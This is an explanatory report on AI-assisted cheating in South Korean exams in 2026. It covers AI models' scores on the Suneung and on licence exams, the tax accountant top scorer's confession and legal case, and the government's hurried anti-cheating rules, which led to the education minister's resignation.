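The models made most of their mistakes on the questions that the exam's writers had meant to be hard. They averaged above 90% on questions worth two or three points and 71% on those worth four. Calculus was their weakest area, at about 78%, compared with 85% for probability and statistics. Letting a model reason for longer helped a lot. GPT-5's score rose from 82.6 to 100 when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from minimal to high, though it then generated four to five times as much text.

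Some models were still too slow. GPT-5 Codex, the most accurate model of late 2025, took 72 minutes to answer the 46 questions, or about 94 seconds each. The tax accountant exam's tax law paper allows one minute per question, so a cheat using GPT-5 Codex would have had to send several questions at once. Claude 4.5 Haiku took five minutes but got nine questions wrong.

The small model gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, got 44 questions right for about one US cent in total. Even then, a cheat didn't need a commercial AI service. But gpt-oss-20B accepts only text, so other software would first have to convert the photograph to text.

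### The papers of November 2026

A year later, several models answered almost every question on the new Suneung correctly, 이 (2026) reported in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*. Koo Yu-gyeom, a computer science student at Soonchunhyang University, tested the models as soon as the questions and answers came out. Koo typed in the questions, attached pictures and graphs as images, and gave the models no search engine or calculator.

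The models answered every elective in Korean and mathematics, along with English, Korean history and 17 social studies and science subjects. Koo averaged the elective scores to get a total out of 450. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 450, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 449.3. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 438. Moonshot's AI is free to use, according to 이데일리's *“무료 AI도 수능 438점”…중국 AI 선전, 국산 업스테이지는 수학 97점* (2026).

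The best South Korean model, LG's K-Exaone 2.5, scored 414.7, more than 35 points behind the leaders. It got full marks in mathematics and 98 in Korean, but only 70.7 out of 100 in social studies and science. Together, those marks are still very good by human standards. They add up to 268.7 out of 300, and a regional education office estimated that candidates would need about 268 or 269 for Seoul National, Yonsei or Korea University, iNews24 reported. The comparison is rough, because a candidate picks two subjects in social studies and science, while the model's mark is an average over all 17.

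Korean-language questions were a weak point for AI models not long ago. *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (2025) tested models on questions about the Korean language from several exams, and they did worst on those from the Suneung. Two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, scored about 60 and 64 out of 100 on KMMLU, a broad set of Korean test questions, according to *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025). By October 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 98.76% on understanding literary passages in a Seoul National University benchmark, according to *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* (서, 2026).

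These are different tests, so their results can't show how fast AI models have improved. Even the 2025 and 2026 Suneung results aren't strictly comparable, because the later exam was easier. The same education office estimated that about 10% of candidates would get the top grade in English, up from 3.11% the year before.

The choice of model still matters. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] "아스트라 100점 vs 루나 83점"…수능 국어 푼 챗GPT, 오답 들여다보니*, gave the 2026 Korean paper to two models available in ChatGPT. Astra scored 100 with either elective. Luna, which OpenAI designed to be fast and cheap, scored 88 with speech and composition and 83 with language and media. The estimated cut-offs for the top grade were 95 and 91 respectively, according to 장 (2026), in *[2027 수능] 국어 95점·수학 확통 89점…1등급 커트라인 윤곽, 국어만 ‘껑충’*, so a student who copied Luna's answers would have missed the top grade with either elective.

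Luna got all 17 reading-comprehension questions right but missed three on grammar and two on a classical novel. On another question, it correctly noted that a student's presentation showed no tourist route, but wrongly chose the option that said it did. A candidate who saw only the option number could not notice such a mistake.

Free tools also varied. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) uploaded the mathematics and English papers to AI tools, leaving out the English listening questions. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, got all 74 questions right in under five minutes, by its own estimate. The free version of Perplexity got 71. Free ChatGPT got all 28 English questions but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, mostly because it marked 12 answers as unconfirmed. The answer keys were already public and Perplexity is a search tool, so it may have found the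 answers online, which makes this test less reliable than Koo's. However, Perplexity left two questions blank, which is unlikely if it was simply copying the key.

Speed was no longer much of a constraint. ChatGPT and Gemini got full marks in the Korean, mathematics and English sections of the Suneung in a little over three minutes, according to *수능 풀어서 정답 알려줘" 챗GPT 시키자…3분 만에 국·영·수 풀어 '만점'* (김, 2026).

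### Reading a page instead of typed text

Most of these scores come from typed questions or the original files, but someone cheating has only a picture of the questions. Typed text gives the model every character exactly, while with a picture it has to identify the characters, whether a small number is an exponent, and which figure in a table belongs under which heading. One misread digit can make the answer wrong even if the method is right. Diagrams are even harder to read, because the information may be in the shape of a curve or the position of a point.

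*Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards* (2025) found that models working from images did worse on Korean school exams than models working from text. It suggested that many commercial models were weaker at reading images in languages other than English.

Pyeon and colleagues measured the effect by giving models the same mathematics questions in both forms. The table shows how many of the 46 questions some of the models got right when instructed in Korean.

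| Model | Typed text | Image of the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Codex | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 41 | 45 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37 | 33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 41 | 31 |
| Grok 4 | 45 | 24 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 44 | 17 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that models consistently did better with text than with images is too strong. Of the 14 models that could read images, eight did worse with them, five did better and one got everything right both ways. But some models did far worse with images. Grok 4 answered nearly all the typed questions correctly but barely half of them from images, evidently because it had trouble reading the questions rather than doing the mathematics.

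Only eight of the 46 questions had diagrams, and the wording of those eight contained enough information to solve them without the picture. An exam with charts that the text doesn't describe would be harder. In Jung's test a year later, the two questions that Perplexity left blank involved an English chart and a function graph. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, converted the pages into images and read those, because the formulas had come through as garbled text.

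All of these images were clean. Pyeon and colleagues, for example, cropped each question from the official file. A hidden camera may capture the page at an angle, out of focus or partly covered by a hand. It also can't capture the English listening questions, which candidates hear over loudspeakers.

### The tax accountant exam and other licences

No published study appears to have tested AI models on the 2026 tax accountant exam. The closest substitute is KMMLU-Pro, a benchmark introduced in *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025). According to *KLEAR* (2026), it has 2,822 questions from the exams for 14 Korean professional licences, in fields including law, taxation and accounting. A companion benchmark, KMMLU-Redux, has 2,587 questions from technical qualification exams. Most of the smart glasses wearers HRDK caught were taking exams of this type.

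KMMLU-Pro came out in July 2025, nine months before the first stage of the 2026 tax exam, so it cannot include questions from that exam. Its questions were already old when researchers assembled them, so a current model's high score could be partly due to contamination, meaning that the model saw the questions during training. KMMLU-Redux was partly an attempt to remove leaked answers from the original KMMLU.

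Message-board users and a YouTuber got perfect scores with AI in November 2026, which makes the top scorer's first-stage mark look unremarkable for an AI model. But the exam paper was almost seven months old by then, and the testers could use models that may not have existed in April. Neither attempt was a controlled test of what a model could have done on exam day.

There are two reasons to think a model could still have done very well. First, models that could answer almost every question on a new Suneung mathematics paper were available five months before the tax exam. Second, the average tax law score was low, so a cheat using a model that got only half of the tax law questions right would have scored 20 points above the average candidate.

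Nobody appears to have published a test of AI models on the second stage, where the answers are essays and marking them would take qualified markers as well as an answer key. Strong results on multiple-choice questions don't show whether a model could write tax and accounting essays good enough to pass.

### How much the equipment still matters

Trials with smart glasses resemble real cheating more closely than tests of the models do, and their results vary far more. Jung (2026), in *[COVER STORY] AI glasses solve 4 CSAT math questions in 10 seconds*, tried a pair made by the Chinese company Rokid in a Seoul optician's shop. The glasses displayed correct answers to four mock Suneung questions in under ten seconds, but sometimes failed to read a question or stopped responding. Rokid made four of the five pairs in the HRDK cases disclosed in October.

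On the day of the 2026 Suneung, two reporters tried AI glasses on exam questions. 채 (2026), in *AI안경 쓰고 수능 풀어보니… 수학 15분 만에 풀고 90점 획득 [2027 수능]*, finished a mathematics paper in 15 minutes and scored 90, around the estimated cut-off for the top grade. Tapping the frame took a photograph, and a green number appeared in the lens about ten seconds later. 박, wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses for ZDNet Korea, got through six questions of the Korean paper in 50 minutes and scored zero.

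The glasses may have used weaker models than Koo did, which could explain part of the gap. A cheat can avoid that limit by sending the pictures to a model of their choice, as the tax exam's top scorer apparently did through a laptop at home. The best models now answer multiple-choice papers well enough that the main difficulty is photographing the page, keeping the connection open and reading the reply. Neither reporter had to do this in front of a proctor, and the glasses that scored 90 made a shutter sound with each picture.

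## What has happened to the top scorer, and what did the search of other exams find?

As of 6 December 2026, Han was still a suspect. No court had tried him, and a judge had refused to let police hold him in custody. The tax service had started the process of cancelling his pass, and the government was checking every national qualification exam of 2026 for similar cases.

### The investigation

The Seoul police opened a formal investigation on 15 November, the day Han confessed. On 17 November they questioned him for about 13 hours on how he had prepared, what equipment he had used, and how the questions and answers were sent. They searched his home the next day, Wikitree reported.

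South Korean courts cannot convict on a confession alone, so the police needed other evidence. They collected his answer papers from HRDK and questioned six proctors, four from the tax exam and two from the accountant exam. None had noticed him cheating. That left the devices as the most important evidence. Han came back on 19, 20 and 23 November while investigators searched the devices for records of the questions he sent and the AI model's answers. Lim said it was unusual to hold so many sessions in such a short time.

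Some of what the police learned makes Han look worse than his video did. According to Wikitree, he spent December 2025 to February 2026 modifying his equipment, which included a calculator he had rebuilt to transmit. He had attended a robotics high school and studied mechanical engineering at university. He also kept the equipment for some time after getting the top score, and investigators saw signs that he was preparing for another exam. Wikitree didn't describe those signs, so it is hard to judge how strong that evidence is.

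According to the police account reported by Wikitree, Han also tried to cheat on the accountant exam, which he sat before the tax exam. He used the same method, but the equipment didn't work properly and he gave up partway through.

### The dispute over detention

On 26 November, police applied for what English-language reports call an arrest warrant, which would have let them hold Han in custody before any trial. South Korean police must apply through prosecutors, who decide whether to take the request to a judge. The Seoul Central prosecutors interviewed Han on 30 November and asked the court for the warrant that day.

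A judge deciding on detention considers whether there are good grounds to suspect the person, whether they are likely to flee or destroy evidence, and how serious the offence is. Police and prosecutors argued that Han had damaged public trust in a state exam and might flee and destroy evidence. Their most concrete point was that some of the devices he had handed in were broken.

Judge Lee Jong-rok of the Seoul Central District Court heard the request for about an hour on the morning of 3 December and refused it at around 8 p.m. iNews24 reported that he said it was hard to see a risk that Han would flee or destroy evidence, given Han's attitude to the investigation and the evidence already gathered.

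The broken devices are a problem for Han. The Korea Times' *Court rejects arrest warrant for top scorer in tax accountant exam cheating* (2026) reports that he didn't answer when reporters asked him on his way into court why he had destroyed them. After the hearing, his lawyer said a later statement would address this. If Han broke the devices to hide something, his cooperation was less complete than it looked. But detention is meant to prevent future interference, and by December the police had his laptop, his phone, his exam papers and the results of a search of his home, so he probably had little left to destroy. The argument that he might flee seems even weaker, since he had turned himself in and kept coming back when the police called him.

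His lawyer said that Han's side had kept the details of the method private, and that he was disappointed with investigators because those details had appeared in the press anyway.

A day earlier, on 2 December, another Seoul court had made the opposite decision in a different case, issuing a warrant for a test-taker accused of using banned devices to cheat in a university entrance exam, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul court issues arrest warrant for test-taker over AI-aided cheating* (2026). The suspect, a man in his 20s, was sitting Hanyang University's essay exam on 29 November when a proctor became suspicious of how he behaved on a visit to the toilet. Staff searched and found suspicious equipment, and police arrested him on the spot. They seized a phone, a storage device, a card reader and a miniature camera, all of which he reportedly admitted were his. Police believe he hid the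 camera on his body and left the phone in the toilet, iNews24 reported.

The allegations against him also cover essay exams at Sungkyunkwan and Gachon universities. The court cited the gravity of the offence and the risks that he would flee or destroy evidence. The different outcomes may be consistent, because Han had confessed before anyone had evidence against him, and police had spent more than two weeks on his devices. The Hanyang suspect was caught during an exam, and when police applied for the warrant they had not yet examined his equipment or established whether anyone had helped him. He is accused of attempting to cheat with AI, which goes further than owning the equipment.

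The judge who refused to detain Han ruled only on whether he should be held while the case continues, not on whether he is guilty. Prosecutors can still charge him and bring him to trial without detaining him, or request another warrant if they find new grounds.

### The offence

The main allegation is obstruction of official duties by fraudulent means. Under Article 137 of South Korea's Criminal Act, the maximum penalty is five years in prison or a fine of 10 million won. Prosecutors must show that the accused intentionally deceived officials, or took advantage of something the officials didn't know, and that the officials acted or decided wrongly as a result.

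In 2003 the Supreme Court held that prisoners don't commit this offence merely by evading their guards to break prison rules. A candidate who hides a phone but never uses it could similarly argue that secretly breaking an exam rule isn't enough to commit the offence.

Cheating that affects a result is different, because the examiners act on false information. In 1967 the Supreme Court applied the offence to slipping answers past an exam supervisor, and in 1986 to taking a driving-licence test in someone else's place. Han's case looks much like these if his confession is true, since HRDK graded the answers as his own work and declared him the top scorer. Whether the answers came from an AI model or a friend makes little difference to the offence.

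Police also suspect Han of obstruction of business, the offence HRDK said on 15 November it would report him for. It carries the same maximum prison term and a maximum fine of 15 million won. The offence covers obstruction of work in general, including that of private bodies, which is why police used it in the Hanyang case. Courts also require only a risk of obstruction, so it could be the easier charge to prove for the accountant exam, where Han's equipment failed and he never got a result.

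Any sentence for Han is hard to predict because prosecutors brought the country's first criminal case over AI glasses only in July 2026, and courts have had little time to establish how to sentence such cases. Korean law allows a judge to reduce the sentence of someone who surrenders, which would help Han. His three months of preparation and cheating in two successive stages would count against him.

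### His pass and the accountant exam

HRDK runs the tax accountant exam, the National Tax Service decides on qualifications, and the Ministry of Finance and Economy oversees the system. The news site Newsway reported that a tax service committee was already considering suspending Han's pass certificate on the day of the confession.

On 16 November, the tax service began proceedings to void his exam and bar him for five years, according to 서울신문's *정부, 세무사 수석합격자 '시험무효·5년 응시자격 정지' 절차 개시* (2026). It was to decide after a hearing, but does not appear to have announced a decision by 6 December. The ban would be longer than the one for cheating in national qualification exams generally, which was three years, according to 이's *국가자격시험 부정행위 땐 응시 제한 3년→10년* (2026).

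The tax service can cancel the pass without waiting for a conviction in the criminal case. An acquittal wouldn't necessarily restore the pass, because cheating can void an exam even when it isn't a crime.

Han has no accountant qualification to lose because he abandoned that exam in its first stage. The financial authorities would decide separately whether to ban him from that exam. The Korea Times editorial *AI cheating* (2026) noted that the Financial Services Commission had been criticized for failing to detect the cheating.

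Candidates who pass the tax exam must also complete practical training and register with the profession before they can practise. On 18 November the Korean Association of Certified Tax Accountants said it would add group discussions and oral interviews to the training that began the next day, and would not register anyone who fell short, 이데일리 reported. Someone who had relied on an AI model for their answers would find it hard to discuss tax law in person. But hundreds of honest candidates now also face a test that didn't exist when they sat the exam.

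Some candidates have decided to sue HRDK for damages because it failed to stop the cheating, according to iNews24. They may find it difficult to show a loss, because Han took at most one place that would have gone to someone else. The other candidates would need to show that more people had cheated, or persuade a court to compensate them for an unfair exam regardless of their own result.

### The review of 528 qualifications

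On the afternoon of the confession, the president's policy chief, Ha Jun-kyung, called an emergency meeting at which the government decided to look for suspected cheating in all national qualification exams. An hour after that meeting began, the labour ministry and HRDK met to plan the search. They agreed to review every exam held in 2026, open a centre for tip-offs, and have a joint task force produce an anti-cheating plan by the end of the year.

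Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026) reported that the probe covered 528 qualification categories. That matches the total of the 491 technical qualifications reported by the news agency Newspim and the 37 professional qualifications Yonhap later reported. Each category is a type of qualification, such as gas engineer or tax accountant, so the number of exam sittings and candidates is much larger.

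The labour ministry said the search would use the "pattern" of the tax exam case but did not define it, 아시아뉴스통신 reported. The obvious signs would be marks far above everyone else's, sudden jumps from earlier years, and large gaps between a person's results in different subjects or stages. Reviewers can calculate all of these from records HRDK already has.

Such a search can find people worth investigating, but it can't show that they cheated. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 16,856 people who sat the tax law paper had cheated, and that a statistical check flagged half of the cheats and 0.5% of the honest candidates. It would flag 5 cheats and 84 honest people, so about 94% of those flagged would be innocent. The same problem generally arises when many people sit an exam and few of them cheat. Korea Pro also raised the concern of how to prove misconduct without penalising honest candidates.

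A stricter check would flag fewer honest people but would catch only cheats who, like Han, scored far more than they needed. Reviewers need evidence besides marks, such as a tip-off, a device or a proctor's report. An interview or practical test would also help, because a candidate with brilliant written answers might do badly in person. But only 15 of the 37 professional qualifications include either, according to Yonhap.

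It is also awkward that HRDK is reviewing its own exams, because its first inquiry found no concrete evidence against Han. The police can do more because they can seize phones and laptops, but they need grounds to suspect someone first. The presidential office said the police would set up dedicated teams for new cheating methods and organised cheating.

A separate task force under the finance ministry, which includes the tax service and HRDK, plans to recheck the scores of everyone who passed the tax exam in the last three to five years, the news site Pressian reported on 16 November. The older results may be more useful as a baseline than for finding AI cheating, since AI models were much weaker for most of that period. If few candidates cheated in those years, their marks show how much results normally vary with the difficulty of the paper.

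The labour ministry's announcement gave no date for the review's results. Reports of Han's court hearing on 3 December did not mention anyone caught through the review or any other successful candidate who had confessed. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the review was less than three weeks old and investigators may not want to name suspects early.

### Cases after the confession

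New cases appeared in exams held after 15 November, under tighter supervision. The first national qualification exam after the confession, held on 21 November, was for security instructors, who train and supervise guards. HRDK caught six candidates across 33 test sites, Electronic Times reported. HRDK had introduced a check that candidates' phones were switched off, and at least one phone rang when staff called it during the exam.

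The violations included possession of electronic devices, and the report described none of them as AI cheating. A candidate whose phone rings has broken the rules, but someone who planned to use the phone would have had good reason to silence it. The case against the Hanyang suspect is more serious because police say he had a hidden camera as well as a phone and used them to try to cheat.

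## What rules were added just before the Suneung, and why did the education minister resign?

The government tightened the Suneung's rules on each of the three days before the exam. Most of the changes were a response to the tax exam's top scorer, who had confessed on 15 November to using a hidden camera. Schools and candidates struggled to keep up, and the education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, resigned over the confusion on 22 November.

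### The plan before the confession

Until the confession, the ministry had mostly prepared for smart glasses. *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating* (Jung, 2026) reports that, as of 11 November, the ministry planned to post one person trained to recognise the glasses at each of the 1,312 test sites. Seoul was training 239 people for its 228 sites. They would not have radio-frequency detectors, which pick up signals from transmitting devices such as phones. The ministry was considering detectors for 2027, after assessing models still in development.

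A proctor who suspected a pair of glasses before the exam would ask the candidate to put them on the desk. The site's inspector would then examine them and refer difficult cases to the education authorities. If the suspicion arose during a period, the check would take place after the period ended. The delay protected honest candidates from interruptions, but someone wearing AI glasses during the mathematics paper could have used them for up to 100 minutes.

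In a poll that the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union released in October, 82.3% of the middle and high school teachers surveyed said it would be difficult to identify smart-glasses wearers under the ministry's procedures. A teacher in Cheongju told Jung that visual checks could miss the more discreet models. The teacher also worried that the checks could unsettle candidates in ordinary glasses, because a brief loss of composure can lead to a wrong answer.

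### The changes of 16 to 18 November

The table lists the main changes in the order the government announced them.

| Date | Rule | Aimed at | What candidates had to do | What staff had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Inspection of all glasses in every period | AI smart glasses | Put glasses on the desk before the first period; keep them on for later checks | Look at every pair |
| 16 November | Hotline | Devices that staff could not identify | Nothing | Refer doubtful cases to the education office or ministry |
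| 16 November | Block on public Wi-Fi | The link between a device and an AI model | Nothing | Nothing in the exam room |
| 17 November | Stickers over buttons | Tiny cameras in clothing | Avoid buttons if possible; roll up both sleeves | Cover each button; check sleeves and collars |
| 17 November | Bags in the corridor | Phones hidden in bags | Leave bags outside the room | Store the bags |
| 17 November | Emergency alert before the exam | Phones that candidates had not handed in | Hand in all devices, switched off | Listen for alarms |
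| 18 November | At least one more alert, without notice | Phones switched on after the first alert | Nothing new | Listen again |
| 18 November | Black pencils only | Cameras hidden in stationery | Bring no other writing materials | Hand out replacements |

Choi announced the first changes to the National Assembly's education committee on 16 November. Besides the glasses checks and the hotline, he promised notices outside every exam room warning of bans and criminal penalties, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to inspect glasses worn by exam candidates* (2026). The ministry had already been planning in October to inspect glasses before each period. Pressian reported that the government also said it would make candidates hand in smart devices, which KICE's October notice already required.

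Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the government would block public Wi-Fi in and around schools. It could not fully block private networks, so it would check their connection records. Yonhap pointed out that candidates could still use a mobile network.

Lawmakers wanted tougher measures. One proposed ten airport-style metal detectors for every school, and several suggested jamming all radio signals at the test sites. The ministry replied that the radio law permits jamming only for purposes such as national security, and that jamming could cut off emergency calls from nearby homes.

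It also ruled out searching every candidate. An official told Newsis that searches needed a legal basis and that some candidates wear medical devices or disability aids. The official also said that a large school has more than 500 candidates, and that searching them at one minute each would affect when they had to arrive. The time problem looks solvable, since 20 people could search 500 candidates in 25 minutes. But parliament could hardly have passed a law on searches in three days.

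The ministry had said that Choi would announce further measures in his own name on 17 November, but Prime Minister Han Seong-sook announced them instead, in an address to the nation. She said that staff would cover every button on candidates' clothes with a sticker and look under sleeves and collars for tiny cameras, according to 김 and 이 (2026), in *韓총리 "수능 시작 전 옷 단추마다 스티커로 가려…1교시 전 안경 전수조사"(종합)*. She also asked candidates not to wear necklaces, rings or hats. 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *韓총리 "수능 감독 인력 8400여명 추가 배치⋯스마트안경·소지품 전수검사"(종합)* that staff would check all of candidates' belongings before the first period and again before the third.

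To carry out these measures, the government added 8,400 people to the 75,000 proctors already assigned. About 6,600 would patrol corridors, roughly five at each site, and 1,800 would deal with smart devices. If the 1,800 included the inspectors planned by 11 November, which is unclear, specialist staff increased by only about 500.

Staff would use metal detectors only on candidates who aroused suspicion. The vice education minister, Choi Eun-ok, explained that bags contain lunch boxes, keys and other metal items, which a detector would not distinguish from a phone. Candidates had previously left their bags at the front of the classroom. The prime minister said that some people had wanted the bags kept further away than the corridor, but that candidates needed their books during breaks.

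The emergency alert was the most unusual measure, since the system is normally used for events such as large earthquakes or war. It makes any phone that is switched on sound an alarm at full volume for 10.5 seconds, and owners cannot opt out. The first plan was to send one alert between 8:25 and 8:30 a.m., before the Korean paper. Yonhap pointed out that a cheat could keep a phone off during the alert and turn it on later.

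President Lee Jae Myung, who was in Manila for a summit, held a video meeting about the exam that evening and then wrote on X that he had told officials to consider also sending alerts during the exam. The next morning the government raised the number of alerts to at least two, according to 박 (2026), in *수능날 ‘위급 재난문자’ 최소 2차례 보낸다…시험 중에도 불시 발송*. In the first, the government would announce that the Suneung was about to start and ask people to help the exam run fairly. In later ones, it would explain that the alert was to prevent cheating and ask people not to be alarmed.

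Just after 1 p.m. on exam day, the newspaper Busan Ilbo had already reported that the ministry would send the second alert at 2:21 p.m., right after the third period (김, 2026, *교육부 '2차 위급 재난문자, 오후 2시 21분 발송… 3교시 종료 직후'*). This timing spared candidates an alarm during the English paper.

The last big change came on the morning of 18 November, less than 24 hours before the exam, when the ministry sent schools an urgent notice titled "Change to items that may be carried into the test site". Candidates could now bring only a black pencil, and no longer a marker pen for the answer sheet, correction tape, an eraser or mechanical pencil leads. iNews24 reported that the aim was to stop candidates hiding tiny cameras in items such as pens and correction tape. Education offices were to buy the tape, erasers and leads and send them to the test sites, while the pens would be provided in the exam rooms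 as usual.

Newspim reported that pencils with an eraser on the end were acceptable, but that a proctor had to check any pencil with a rubber grip.

The proposed punishment also changed quickly. On 11 November the ministry wanted to lengthen the one-year retake ban to three years. By 16 November Choi was talking about three to ten years, and on 17 November the prime minister proposed ten. She also said that global technology companies had agreed to help with investigations after the exam, such as when someone appeared to have sent photos of the exam paper to an AI model.

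### How candidates and teachers experienced the changes

The shortage of time caused trouble in schools before the exam began. Schools had to find their own stickers because nobody had settled who would supply them, according to *막판에 “흑색연필만 허용”… 19일 55만명 ‘대혼돈 수능’* (박, 2026). The newly assigned proctors trained by video call the day before the exam. Wikitree reported that a teacher on bereavement leave for a grandmother received a request for extra proctors.

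Teachers also objected to their new duties. Proctors already had to watch the room, and now they had to judge whether glasses, a button or an eraser contained a camera. The teachers' union in Incheon asked the government to provide specialist equipment and a proper detection system instead of making proctors responsible, Insight reported. The prime minister had promised not to leave the burden to individual proctors, and the extra staff and the hotline helped, but most of the new checks still depended on somebody looking closely at a candidate.

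The changes affected what candidates wore and packed. Park (2026), in *Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears*, spoke to several candidates outside a test site in Seoul. Shin Ha-seong, who wears ordinary horn-rimmed glasses, feared that a proctor would mistake them for smart glasses, and had heard of others switching to metal frames. Yong Ye-jun, who also wears horn-rimmed glasses, said that one rule after another had changed until he no longer knew what to pack. Hyun Bin avoided buttons on everything except his coat, but doubted that the measures had reassured many students.

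Some people found the rules funny. Joke pictures of clothes covered in buttons spread online the day before the exam, as Newspim reported.

On the morning of the exam, candidates at Jamsil High School in Seoul took off their glasses and rolled up both sleeves at 8:10, half an hour before the first paper, according to Segye Ilbo. The first alert went off at 8:30 and exposed 22 phones. The vice minister said around midday that she knew of no site where this had delayed the start, according to 박 (2026), in *교육부 "수능 위급재난문자 발송으로 스마트폰 미제출자 22명 적발*. The disruption therefore seems to have been mostly in the preparation, though the measures could have disturbed candidates without delaying the exam.

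The opposition People Power Party held a forum on 23 November at which candidates, parents and educators complained about the response. The head of an alternative school had heard of students who came in short sleeves to avoid suspicion, and said that people who had worked honestly for 12 years had been suspected from the start. The speakers were invited by a party that was attacking the government, so they were probably angrier than most families, but some of their complaints match what the candidates in Seoul said.

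One speaker, who had taken the Suneung five times, had never seen anyone use an AI device in the exam but said that rumours about the devices were demoralising, according to 김 (2026), in *12년 공부하고 잠재적 범죄자"⋯수험생·학부모 '늑장 대응' 분노*. The checks could not settle this worry. Students whose scores went up also feared that others would accuse them of cheating, which was reasonable after what happened to honest candidates in the tax exam.

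### Calls to postpone the exam

Some experts and politicians wanted the government to postpone the Suneung until it had reliable ways to stop cheating, according to ABC News' *Glasses and shirt buttons will be examined to stop cheating* (2026). A delay would inconvenience everyone but might make the exam fairer.

The ministry ruled out a delay on 16 November, saying it would cause even more disruption. By then lorries were taking the question papers from a printing plant in Sejong to education offices around the country. A delay would have meant guarding the papers for longer, and probably keeping the people who wrote them in isolation. Candidates had prepared for 19 November, and universities had planned their admissions around that date.

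With a delay of a week or two, schools could have bought stickers and erasers, trained proctors properly and told candidates the rules once. That would have prevented much of the confusion, but it probably wouldn't have made hidden cameras much easier to find. The ministry had not yet chosen any radio-frequency detectors, and general searches or jamming would have required changes in the law. A delay long enough for these measures would have conflicted with the university admissions timetable.

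Shin made a point similar to Park's. He had wanted a postponement, but thought that an extra week without proper measures would only have produced more cheats. That seems right, since potential imitators had just learned roughly how to cheat from the confession.

The government therefore had a good case against a short delay on security grounds, but a weaker one on grounds of disruption. It kept the original date to avoid disruption, but caused a good deal of it anyway by changing the rules so late.

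### Why Choi resigned

Choi's position weakened sharply on 16 November, at the hearing where he announced the first new checks. Park Jeong-hoon, an opposition lawmaker, asked whether he was confident of catching 100% of those who cheated with a small camera on their clothes and a tiny earphone. Choi said he didn't think he could. Park said this reflected badly on the whole government, and Choi explained that he meant it would be hard for him personally, because of his age. Park replied that he was asking about the proctors, not the minister's age. 이 (2026) recorded the exchange in *AI 부정행위 100% 잡아낼 자신 있나” 묻자, 최교진 “못 할 것 같다*.

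Many English-language accounts merge the two answers and leave out the "100%", which makes Choi sound as if he had given up on stopping AI cheating. Nobody could honestly have promised to catch every hidden camera among hundreds of thousands of candidates. The vice minister told the same hearing that catching everyone would be very difficult without cutting off communications. But Choi was the minister in charge, and three days before the exam he could not clearly explain what proctors could do. When he tried to pass the question to an official, Park took this to mean that Choi had no confidence in the plan.

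By the next day someone had filed a criminal complaint accusing him of neglecting his duties, Herald Business reported. On 20 November Ko Min-jung, a lawmaker from the ruling party, also criticized him, saying that the ministry's efforts had produced results but that it had missed the best time to act, and that Choi had only made people more anxious, according to Pressian.

According to a report on the morning of 22 November, Choi had said he would resign if the person who appointed him asked him to. Insight reported that the People Power Party told him to leave voluntarily. Later that day he offered his resignation. He said in a statement that last-minute changes had inconvenienced the public, especially candidates, and that as minister he could not escape criticism for inadequate preparation, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean education minister resigns over college entrance exam confusion*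 (2026).

Lee accepted the resignation within an hour, ending Choi's 14 months in office. *Education minister resigns amid backlash over CSAT anti-cheating measures* (Jung, 2026) reported that the speed led to speculation that the president had in effect dismissed him. Choi's remark that morning fits this, but it also fits the simpler explanation that he knew he had lost support and Lee saw no reason to keep him. Lee also ordered a review of how the country manages its national exams, according to *South Korea's education minister quits over exam cheating chaos* (The Straits Times, 2026).

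Choi took responsibility for decisions that were not all his. The prime minister announced the button stickers, and the extra alerts followed an order from Lee, but the notice about pencils came from Choi's ministry.

### Could the ministry have acted sooner?

Critics argue that the ministry had months to prepare after the first smart glasses cases in May. A writer of Suneung practice questions said at the opposition's forum that the whole problem was that officials acted too late. He said warnings about tiny wearable devices combined with AI had circulated for months, and education authorities under any government should have acted on them. He also thought that talk of a postponement had made officials so anxious to appear calm that they missed their chance to act.

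The government's best defence is that it had prepared for the cheating method it knew about. Nearly all the earlier cases involved glasses, and by 11 November the ministry had banned them by name, written instructions for proctors and begun training inspectors. It learned of the top scorer's method only on 15 November. Once that method was public, anyone could try to copy it, so waiting until the next year's exam to respond would have been hard to justify. The vice minister said that "excessive measures are necessary" in the circumstances, and that an unfair Suneung would be worse than a disaster.

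That defence works better for the rules on buttons than for the late plans to find hidden phones. The government began to worry about buttons because of the confession, but candidates have had phones to hide for decades, and in May a candidate in Incheon used ChatGPT on an ordinary smartphone in a state exam. The ministry could have planned the corridor bags, extra corridor staff and alerts over the summer.

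Small cameras were not completely unexpected either, since HRDK had warned its staff about them in April. The education ministry may not have seen that warning. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s education minister quits as AI cheating scandal exposes gaps* (2026) also pointed to rules on concealed cameras that had stalled for years. The ministry probably could not have fixed that alone.

The government could also have responded quickly by announcing all the rules at once instead of in three instalments. It knew from 15 November that the camera was small and hidden, and stationery was an obvious place to hide one. If the first announcement on 16 November had included the pencil rule, candidates would have had two more days to prepare and schools two more days to find the erasers.

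## How many Suneung candidates were caught, and how many used AI?

By 25 November 2026, the education ministry had recorded 474 breaches of the Suneung's rules, 163 of which involved an electronic device. It had filed criminal complaints against six candidates. No candidate had been confirmed to have used AI, though police were still examining seized devices.

### Why the totals differ

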